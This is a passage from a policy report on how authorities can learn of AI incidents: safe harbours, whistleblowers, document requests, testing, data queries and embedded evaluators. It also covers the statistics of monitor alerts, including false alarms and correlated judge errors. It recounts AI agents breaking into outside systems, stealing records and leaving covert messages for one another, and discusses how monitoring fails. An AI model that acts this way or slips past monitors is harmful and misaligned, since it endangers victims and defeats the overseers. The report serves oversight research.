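CIRCIA, the US cyber reporting law, already bars agencies from basing enforcement solely on a company's report and plaintiffs from using the report in court, but both may use the company's underlying records. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* goes further and suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back in stages for participating in good faith, so they would lose money if they stopped reporting.

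In the earlier example, a safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting from $10 million to $3 million would make reporting worthwhile whenever the chance of discovery was above one in ten, instead of one in three. Raising the cost of concealment from $30 million to $100 million would have the same effect. But heavier penalties for concealment don't encourage companies to look for incidents, whereas a safe harbour makes looking less risky.

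The main objection to a safe harbour is that it protects negligent companies. Suppose a company saves money by not monitoring its AI agents, and one of them steals a hospital's records. If reporting gave broad immunity, the company could file a report and leave the hospital to pay for the damage. Other companies would then have less reason to spend on prevention.

Lawmakers can meet much of this objection by attaching conditions. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines and other companies can avoid a fine for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly, before the FAA learns of it, stop it at once and fix its cause. An AI safe harbour could similarly protect only prompt and complete reports, exclude recklessness, and leave victims free to sue. OpenAI would have lost its protection in the Medicare case if the law had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, since it took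 at least 29 days to report.

A complete report is harder to define. OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack came quickly but was wrong about why the agents had broken in. If a company lost its protection over such a mistake, others would wait to report until their investigations were over. The law should therefore define a complete report as everything the company knows at the time, followed by corrections, and withdraw protection only if the company knowingly left something out. Somebody must be able to check the company's records to find out whether it did.

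The federal government may be moving in this direction. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This would help less than it seems, because federal agencies can't promise that states or private plaintiffs won't take legal action. States have so far been the most active in the Hugging Face case.

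GovAI is right to recommend a trial, because evidence from aircraft pilots may not apply to AI companies. The number of reports alone would be a poor measure of success, since companies could file many trivial ones. A better measure would be the share of incidents uncovered by outsiders that companies had already reported to the authority.

### Employees and outside researchers

Some reports don't depend on the company's consent. Employees often see a problem first, but speaking up can cost them money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google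 DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns.

Ordinary whistleblower laws often don't cover AI risks, because they protect people who report violations of the law and many AI risks aren't illegal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices strange network traffic may not qualify, and a typical near miss may not be dangerous enough for a report about it to be protected.

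The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025 for people who suspect a breach of the AI Act, and EU whistleblower protection has covered such reports since August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues want the US Congress to widen the protections in pending federal bills.

Whistleblowers can only report what they recognise as a problem. The OpenAI team that saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026 apparently didn't treat this as an incident, so better legal protection would probably not have led to a warning. Legal protection would have helped more if somebody had raised the alarm and a manager had ignored it.

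Outside researchers can find evidence of what a company's agents did without access to its offices or logs if the agents leave traces in public. Researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki and the evidence about RubyGems. Outside researchers usually see too little to establish what an agent was trying to do, as the dispute over RubyGems shows. But a credible report from them helps an authority decide what to ask the developer. Researchers also take legal risks when they test a system without permission, so a safe harbour for good-faith research could bring in reports that a safe harbour for companies would not.

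For open-weight models, outside reports may be the only ones. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent incident reporting, partly because of a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto. Researchers there showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread from device to device. If criminals released such a worm, the first reports would have to come from victims or from researchers who happened to catch a copy.

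Employees and researchers can also make companies more willing to report, because they raise the chance that an incident becomes public anyway. Neely thinks this happened in the Trajectory case, where no regulator required a report. Trajectory and Epoch published their accounts on the same day, and each knew the other would publish.

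## How regulators can get company data directly

Compulsory and voluntary reports reach an authority only after someone decides to send them. An authority with direct access to a company's data can look for problems that nobody has reported or noticed. As of early December 2026, no public authority appears to have a live feed of data from an AI developer. The European Commission can demand documents and test models, while American and British institutes test models with the developers' consent. Other industries have accepted much more intrusive access, but for AI such access exists only in private arrangements and proposals.

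| Form of access | What the authority sees | How fresh it is | What it costs the authority | How the company could shape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | Written answers and the records it asked for | Weeks to months old | A few lawyers and analysts | By choosing what to write down and what to leave out |
| Testing a model | How one version behaves under test | Current | Specialist staff and computing power | By supplying a different version or recognising the tester |
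| Queries on data the company keeps | Counts and summaries | Hours to months old | A shared data format and staff to maintain it | By defining events so that fewer of them count |
| Continuous feed | Every event of an agreed kind | Seconds to days old | Storage, security and people to read it | By tampering with the measurements or leaving gaps |
| Officials inside the company | Almost anything they think to look at | Immediate | Salaries | By steering them or winning them over |

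### Requests for documents

The European Commission's *Article 91* page sets out the mildest of the Commission's powers under the AI Act. The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The Commission can fine a developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

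The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

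In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic where the summer's incidents affected the EU and what they have changed since. Uuk reports that the Commission wants to know about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

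On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Hugging Face attack had ended almost five months earlier, on 13 July. Formal proceedings could open in December or January. This pace may be reasonable for deciding whether a company broke the law, but it is far too slow for warning anyone about the attack.

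The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is responsible for stopping unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can ask whether a company misled its customers about safety, but it has no general duty to track AI security risks. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and if the company refuses to comply, the agency has to go to court.

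When an authority requests information in writing, it has to know what to ask, and the company writes the answer. A company can leave a misleading impression without writing anything false. Some evidence of this comes from METR, the nonprofit evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. It used the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which contained examples that the public version left out.

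Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The withheld examples didn't change that conclusion, but they led them to think that the company's monitoring, which matters a great deal for early warning, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An authority that read only the public report would have been too confident that Anthropic would notice an incident.

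This was a fairly light review of one document, and the reviewers saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write for internal readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a second example from a different section of the same report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both statements can be true, but they would leave a regulator with different levels of concern.

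METR had the private version and a lot of other unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Testing the model

If documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check whether a developer is complying or to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

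The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can start this process by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, as the European Commission's *Article 90* page explains. A simple majority of its members has to agree, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer but can't demand it directly, so most alerts will probably rest on public evidence, published research and what members hear from colleagues. The Commission then decides whether to act.

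The detailed rules give the AI Office more access than Article 92 alone suggests. They have been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. They may also get any level of access available to the developer's own employees.

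The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train the model on them, or give the evaluators' account stricter safeguards than other accounts. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

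These powers are strong for examining a model, but they aren't designed for monitoring how people use it, and the rules on access don't mention customers' conversations. Testing can establish whether a model is able to help with a break-in, but the authority needs records of use to detect that someone is breaking in. The authority also pays for staff who can design such tests, and it competes for them with the companies it is testing.

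Britain and the United States rely on companies' consent. The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces US government testing to agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. A US executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise any requirement for government approval before a model's release.

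If a developer consents, an institute can get access to a model weeks before customers do, which incident reports can't provide. But the developer decides how long the testers have and what they can see. Perez reports that OpenAI objected to the government's request in June to delay the release of GPT-5.6 but delayed it anyway, so a company may comply with a request even when no law requires it to. Whether it complies probably depends on what else the government could do to it, which can change with each administration.

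Testing can also let an authority discover an incident first, without waiting for a company to notify it. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that the British institute reported an incident that happened while its own staff were testing Claude Mythos 5.

### Queries on data that stay with the company

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system called Sentinel that lets it study the health records of more than 100 million people without collecting them. Congress told the agency to build such a system in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had stayed on sale for five years despite raising the risk of heart attacks. A query works as follows:

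1. Each data partner, usually a health insurer or a hospital group, copies its records into a common format and keeps them on its own computers.
2. The FDA's coordinating centre writes a program that, for example, counts the patients who started a certain drug and later went to hospital with severe bleeding.
3. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and checks the output.
4. The partners send back counts and summaries, and the centre combines them.

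One early use of Sentinel concerned dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in 2010. Doctors soon reported many cases of serious bleeding. All blood thinners cause some bleeding, so the FDA needed to know whether dabigatran caused more than warfarin, the older drug it was replacing. Doctors had largely stopped reporting bleeding from warfarin because it was well known. A query through Sentinel's pilot version found that the rate of serious bleeding was 1.8 to 2.6 times as high among new warfarin users as among new dabigatran users, so the reports had been misleading.

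The query was quick, but it didn't fully account for differences between the patients on each drug. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients did, and found that major bleeding in the stomach and gut was about 28% more common with dabigatran, while bleeding inside the skull was much rarer. An authority can use a simple query to decide what to examine next, but shouldn't treat its result as final.

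Sentinel costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Its data are often months old, because insurers take time to settle claims and the partners update their copies only periodically. AI developers could provide more recent data, since their logs exist within seconds.

A similar system for AI could have helped in the Hugging Face attack. When Hugging Face reported an unknown attacker on 16 July, an authority could have sent the addresses of the affected servers to the dozen or so frontier developers and asked whether any of their agents had connected to them between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI could then have found a match on 17 July, three days before the two companies themselves linked the attack to OpenAI's agents and two days before the agents read OpenAI's stored secrets. The other developers would only have had to answer "no". This assumes that OpenAI kept searchable network records for its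 test agents.

Such a query is easy because a server address means the same thing to every company. Asking how often agents try to get around their limits would be much harder, since each company would count attempts differently. Sentinel has a similar problem because hospitals record diagnoses differently, and it deals with this by using the common format and checking each partner's data.

An authority could also check the developer's counts by staging attacks itself. Suppose it staged 100 attacks through ordinary customer accounts, and the developer's count included 60 of them. If the developer reported 3,000 attacks in a month, the real number would be around 5,000, provided the staged attacks were about as easy to spot as real ones. The test would work only if the developer couldn't tell which accounts belonged to the authority.

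### A continuous feed

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent in minutes and recovered almost as fast. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full explanation of this "flash crash", partly because they had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock markets, responded by ordering the industry to build the Consolidated Audit Trail. This database collects every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and options, and links each one to the customer behind it.

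The SEC adopted the rule in 2012, but brokers began reporting only in 2020. The planners had expected about 58 billion records a day, but the system now takes in hundreds of billions on an ordinary trading day. Its operating budget has been around $250 million a year. Brokers and exchanges also pay to collect and send the data. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the whole industry would spend about $2.4 billion on setup and $1.7 billion a year after that.

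Even this system provides data with a delay. Brokers have until 8 a.m. the next trading day to report, and regulators wait several more days for corrected data. That is soon enough to reconstruct a crash or catch a manipulator, but too late to stop a crash in progress.

Privacy has been in dispute from the start. The original design included investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it allowed brokers to stop reporting names, addresses and birth years. Investors who sued in Texas in 2024 argue that the government has no right to collect the trading records of millions of people it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing.

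The industry has also fought over who pays. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to split the cost between the exchanges and the brokers on each side of a trade. A federal appeals court threw the plan out in July 2025. The judges found that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers, and that it had relied on an outdated estimate of the costs.

An authority could store the data for a similar system for AI. If each of a service's 100 million daily conversations took up 10 kilobytes, they would total one terabyte a day, which fits on a cheap hard drive. Agents' logs are longer, but still manageable. The bigger obstacles are that the authority would have to filter all this text as the developers do, with the same enormous number of false alarms, and that it would hold conversations far more sensitive than people's share trades.

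A feed of measurements makes more sense. A developer could automatically report, for example, the number of agent runs, how many a monitor covered, how many severe alerts it raised and how long staff took to resolve them. An authority could then notice a sudden rise in alerts within minutes and phone the company about it, without seeing anyone's conversations.

US coal plants already report emissions in roughly this way. Instruments in their chimneys record sulphur dioxide and other gases every hour, and the plants send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency each quarter. If an instrument breaks down, the plant has to fill the gap with substitute figures, which assume higher emissions the more often the instrument fails, so the plant gains nothing by switching it off. Regulators could apply the same rule to an AI feed by counting any period in which a developer didn't monitor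 its agents as a period of severe alerts, unless the developer could show otherwise.

However, automatic reporting doesn't guarantee honest reporting. China set stricter limits on sulphur dioxide for existing coal plants from July 2014, and the plants' monitors sent their readings to the authorities. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) checked the readings from 256 plants before and after the change against sulphur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite, which the plants couldn't influence.

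The plants' own readings fell by 13.9% on average after the new limits began. Where the limits were looser, the satellite data broadly matched these readings. In the "key regions", where the limit was 50 milligrams per cubic metre instead of 200, the plants reported large falls that did not appear in the satellite data. Some of the difference could come from other pollution nearby, because the satellite measured the air over a whole area. But the mismatch appeared where plants had the most trouble complying, which suggests that some falsified readings or left out bad ones.

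An AI authority would need an outside check on company data, equivalent to the satellite. Victims' reports and planted test cases could provide part of it. Records from cloud companies might also help, since agents can't run without chips. If a developer reported half as many agent runs as its computing bill implied, the authority could ask it to explain the gap. There is no good outside check on what agents do in a closed test environment, because they leave no trace elsewhere until they get out.

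### Officials inside the company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in 1978, and extended the practice after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. Each site normally has at least two. They have an office there and can enter almost any area without notice, read the plant's logs and sit in on meetings. Federal rules forbid the plant from warning its staff that an inspector is on the way. Inspectors usually move to a different site within seven years, so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The plants pay for inspections through fees of around $300 an hour.

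An inspector on site may still not understand what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressure. NRC inspectors had worked at the plant throughout the years the hole was growing. Some of the agency's staff had seen signs of the corrosion but had not recognised how serious it was, and the plant's owner had given the agency misleading information. OpenAI's own staff made a similar mistake in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

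AI companies have begun to accept something like resident inspectors, though not from the government. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei said Anthropic would do this regardless of what the others did. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

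METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment that METR carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment.

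An outside request for records led Anthropic, almost by accident, to an incident it had missed. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins at other organisations. In August, while preparing records for METR, it came across a set that this search had missed and found a fourth break-in among them, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might have taken even longer than seven months to find the January break-in.

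The same work also showed how much control the company keeps over what is published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when this happened, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still had to take many of METR's conclusions on trust.

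Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

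METR has criticized Anthropic, though. Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced METR. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Unlike the owner of a nuclear plant, who can't turn away the NRC's inspectors, an AI company could end the arrangement just when the evaluators found something embarrassing.

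Changing this would take a law. In November, Amodei called for legislation that includes placing outside evaluators inside developers. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* reported that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside developers. It is not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Perez also wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to the evidence they need before ordering anyone to stop a system.

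Embedded evaluators would cost far less than a market-wide database. A government would need about 30 staff to put two or three people in each of a dozen companies. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $12 million a year, around a twentieth of the budget of the Consolidated Audit Trail. Recruiting them at that rate would be harder than funding them, because AI companies offer the same people much more.

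### Privacy and the law on searches

Many people would use AI models differently if they thought officials might be reading their conversations. A government could also misuse this access, for example to find out what journalists or political opponents had been asking. These are good reasons to keep customers' conversations out of any routine feed.

Privacy concerns matter less for break-ins by agents in training or testing, because no customers are involved and an authority could read every log without learning anything about the public. When criminals misuse a released model, the evidence is in their conversations with it, and the authority can't tell in advance which conversations those are. For these cases, a query that returns only counts, or a warrant for particular accounts, seems a better fit than a feed.

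The Fourth Amendment limits what US authorities can demand from companies, because its ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as individuals. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge the demand first before a neutral decision-maker. The court recognises an exception for "closely regulated" industries, but it listed only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. Nuclear plants accept inspectors as a condition of their licences. AI developers don't need a licence, so Congress would probably have to create one or give developers a way to challenge each demand.

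A 2018 New York City law came even closer to a continuous feed by requiring Airbnb and other home-rental platforms to hand over data on all their hosts every month. A federal judge blocked it in January 2019, finding that the companies would likely succeed in arguing that it was an unreasonable search. The city later settled for a narrower set of data. A law that demanded regular data on every user of an AI model would probably face the same challenge, and one limited to the developer's own test agents would be easier to defend.

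EU law also restricts bulk data collection. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim, but found that the directive went much further than necessary. Targeted requests under Article 91 avoid this problem because they concern a company's conduct and rarely require information that identifies its users.

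### Trade secrets and the security of the data

Developers worry that regulators will leak their training methods to competitors. To prevent leaks, the EU's rules require outside experts to promise confidentiality, require checks on their security arrangements before they are appointed, and bar the Commission from disclosing business secrets except under strict conditions. The redactions in METR's assessment are an argument for giving an authority confidential access, because Anthropic let METR see the evidence and objected only to publishing it.

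Secrecy makes it harder for the authority to warn people later. Firms that receive a warning will want to know why they should switch off a useful product, and the authority may not be able to tell them everything. In most cases it won't need to, because a firm can block a malicious instruction or fix a flaw without learning how the developer trained the model.

A government store of this data would also attract thieves, and governments have a poor record of protecting such data. In 2015 the United States revealed that hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's system for company filings and stole unpublished results, which traders used to make at least $4.1 million. The break-in strengthened the case against storing investors' names in the Consolidated Audit Trail, which the SEC was then preparing.

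An AI authority's files could be more dangerous than either, because they might describe unfixed flaws and methods of getting past safeguards that work on several models. If the authority kept copies of models' weights, a single break-in could release all of them. It can avoid the most serious risks by testing models on the developers' own computers, which the EU's rules allow, and by deleting details of flaws once companies have fixed them. The Sentinel design reduces the danger further because the raw records never leave the companies, so a thief who broke into the central office would find mostly counts.

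## How reports and alerts are turned into a warning signal

Most alerts about AI systems are false, even when the detector is very accurate, because dangerous exchanges are rare. Before it can warn anyone, an authority has to find the few real alerts and work out from incomplete reports whether a problem is growing.

### Why most alerts are false

The share of alerts that are real depends on how common attacks are, how many of them the detector catches, and how many innocent exchanges it wrongly flags:

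share of alerts that are real = (attack rate × catch rate) ÷ (attack rate × catch rate + (1 − attack rate) × false flag rate)

The classifier in the earlier example, which caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent conversations, raised about 110 false alerts for every real one. The ratio gets worse when attacks are rarer. If the world's developers handled one billion exchanges a day, of which 100 were dangerous, a detector with the same error rates would raise 90 true alerts and about a million false ones, so only about one alert in 11,000 would be real. Catching every attack would add only ten true alerts, while cutting the rate of false alerts by 90% would remove about 900,000 false ones.

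Published test results hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) looked at 11 evaluations of detectors that search the record of an agent's actions for signs that an attacker has hijacked the agent. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

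They then tested their own detectors. One scored 0.879 on a standard accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, it still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. On a test set where half the sessions contained attacks, about four in five of its alerts would be true.

After training on one set of agent records, none of the detectors did better than chance on another set, either. An existing monitor, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request, did much better on the new data. But with an open-weight model, more than nine in ten of its alerts would still have been false at a 2% attack rate. An authority should therefore ask developers how often their detectors raise false alarms on the developers' own traffic, and give little weight to benchmark scores.

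Checking fewer exchanges can greatly reduce false alerts. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the exchanges checked. Suppose all 100 dangerous exchanges were among the one million in which an agent used a password or moved money. A detector that checked only those would still raise 90 true alerts but only about 1,000 false ones. It would miss any attack that involved neither passwords nor money transfers.

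### Why a second check helps less than it should

Developers already recheck flagged conversations with a slower model. If this recheck had the same error rates as the detector and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 true alerts and only about 1,000 of the million false ones. About 7.5% of the remaining alerts would be real, and staff could read them all.

But checks are rarely independent. If the detector flags an innocent exchange, such as a student asking how a computer virus works, the recheck will probably flag it too. If the recheck repeated a fifth of the detector's false alarms, 200,000 would remain.

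Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 pairs, all nine models were wrong together 51 times. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

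effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

Comparing sentences is a different task from spotting attacks, so security monitors may share more or fewer errors. But a developer takes a particular risk when it uses one of its own models to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and tends to overrate models from its own provider. Agreement between checks can't rule this out because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points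 out, models that consistently make the same mistake never contradict each other.

Two checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. A model that reads conversations and a bank that looks for missing money make mistakes for different reasons. If both flag the same agent on the same day, the alert deserves to be taken much more seriously than if two models flag the same text. An authority that receives reports from developers and victims is better placed than any one company to make that comparison.

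### Comparing one model with the others

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but the reports don't show how many people took the drug without side effects. A regulator can still check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A common measure of this is the proportional reporting ratio, which Britain's Yellow Card scheme uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*.

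An AI authority could do the same with incident reports. Suppose 20 of its 400 reports about one model involve stolen passwords, compared with 30 of its 6,000 reports about all other models.

| | Stolen passwords | Other incidents | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in question | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other models | 30 | 5,970 | 6,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = (20 ÷ 400) ÷ (30 ÷ 6,000) = 5% ÷ 0.5% = 10

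*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual conditions for a signal: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square value of at least 4. Chi-square gets larger as chance becomes a less likely explanation. Here it is about 92, so the authority should investigate.

A ratio of 10 doesn't mean the model is ten times as dangerous. Cutroneo and colleagues treat the method as a first screen, after which experts must read the individual reports. They criticise published studies that use such ratios to claim that a drug causes harm or to rank drugs by risk. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS*, a study of a rare side effect, notes that publicity can affect what people report. After the Hugging Face attack, people may have become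 more likely to report strange behaviour by OpenAI's agents than the same behaviour by another company's.

The ratio also depends on how many other reports there are about the same model. If its developer filed another 1,600 reports of trivial faults, only 20 of 2,000 reports would involve stolen passwords, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 2. A developer could do this deliberately. An authority can guard against it by leaving trivial faults out of the comparison.

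AI authorities will need many more reports before they can use this method. Cutroneo and colleagues consider a database of 500 reports small, and AI companies disclosed only dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026. Even with enough reports, authorities using the ratio would miss an attack that worked equally well on every model, because the share of such reports would rise for all of them and the ratio would stay close to 1.

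### Comparing this week with the past

To notice a rise that affects all models, an authority has to compare current reports with earlier ones. A method from factory quality control, the cumulative sum, does this by keeping a running total of how far each week's count exceeds the expected number. *Epidemiology of pertussis in Alberta, Canada 2004–2015* used it in this form to identify outbreaks of whooping cough:

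new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's count − baseline − allowance)

The baseline is the normal count, and the allowance stops small random rises from adding up. The authority raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. For example, the baseline might be 4 reports a week, the allowance 1 and the threshold 5.

| Week | Reports | Calculation | Total | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
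| 1 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 4 − 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 4 − 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 7 | 1 + 7 − 4 − 1 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 3 + 8 − 4 − 1 | 6 | Yes |

Several high weeks close together trigger the alarm here. No single week is very unusual. With an average of 4 reports a week, chance alone would produce a week with 8 or more about once in 20 weeks.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) adapted the method in the 1990s to look for outbreaks of Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. *Using laboratory-based surveillance data for prevention* (Hutwagner, Maloney et al., 1997) describes a program that compared each week's cases of each strain with those from the same week in the previous five years. In May 1995 it flagged a rise in Salmonella Stanley, a strain with only 219 reported US cases in all of 1994. Investigators traced the international outbreak to alfalfa sprouts,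 a source of Salmonella they hadn't known about. Local doctors often miss such outbreaks because each sees only a few cases. An attack on AI agents that hits one firm in each of many cities would be hard to notice for the same reason.

An AI authority doesn't have five years of comparable data. Developers release new models every few months, and a popular release could double the usual number of reports even if it posed no new danger. The authority would probably have to use a short baseline and recalculate it after each major release. Its alarms would be least reliable just after a release, when people know least about the new model.

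The CDC program also had a simpler rule that would work well for AI. If a state reported a strain it hadn't seen in five years, the program flagged it immediately. An AI authority could investigate the first report of any new kind of incident without waiting for a trend. When agents were found leaving messages for one another on a German wiki, for example, one credible report was enough to justify asking every developer whether its agents did the same.

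### Reports that haven't arrived yet

Recent weeks always look quieter than they were, because some reports about them are still to come. Epidemiologists correct for this with a method called nowcasting, which in its simplest form is a division:

estimated incidents = reports received so far ÷ share of reports that usually arrive by this point

If an authority has received 12 reports about last month, and 40% of a month's reports usually arrive by this point, there were probably about 30 incidents. Without correcting for late reports, the authority might think last month was quiet and miss a rise.

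The estimate is rough because, even if the 40% is exactly right, chance could easily put the real number in the low 20s or the high 30s. The 40% may also be out of date. If a new law made companies report faster, so that 80% of reports arrived within the month, the 12 reports would mean only about 15 incidents. Correcting with the old 40% would then double the estimate and cause a false alarm.

Delays also differ a lot between kinds of incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found an average delay of 170 days between incident and report for 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database. Some very late reports raised that average, as the paper's fitted curve implies that half of the reports arrived within about 17 days. For deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people), the median delay since 2021 was one day. An authority that applied a correction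 based on self-driving car delays to deepfakes would greatly overestimate how many reports were still to come.

Nowcasting can correct only for delays seen in past data. If developers never discover a third of their agents' break-ins, those break-ins don't appear in the records of past delays, so the correction leaves them out.

### Counting use as well as harm

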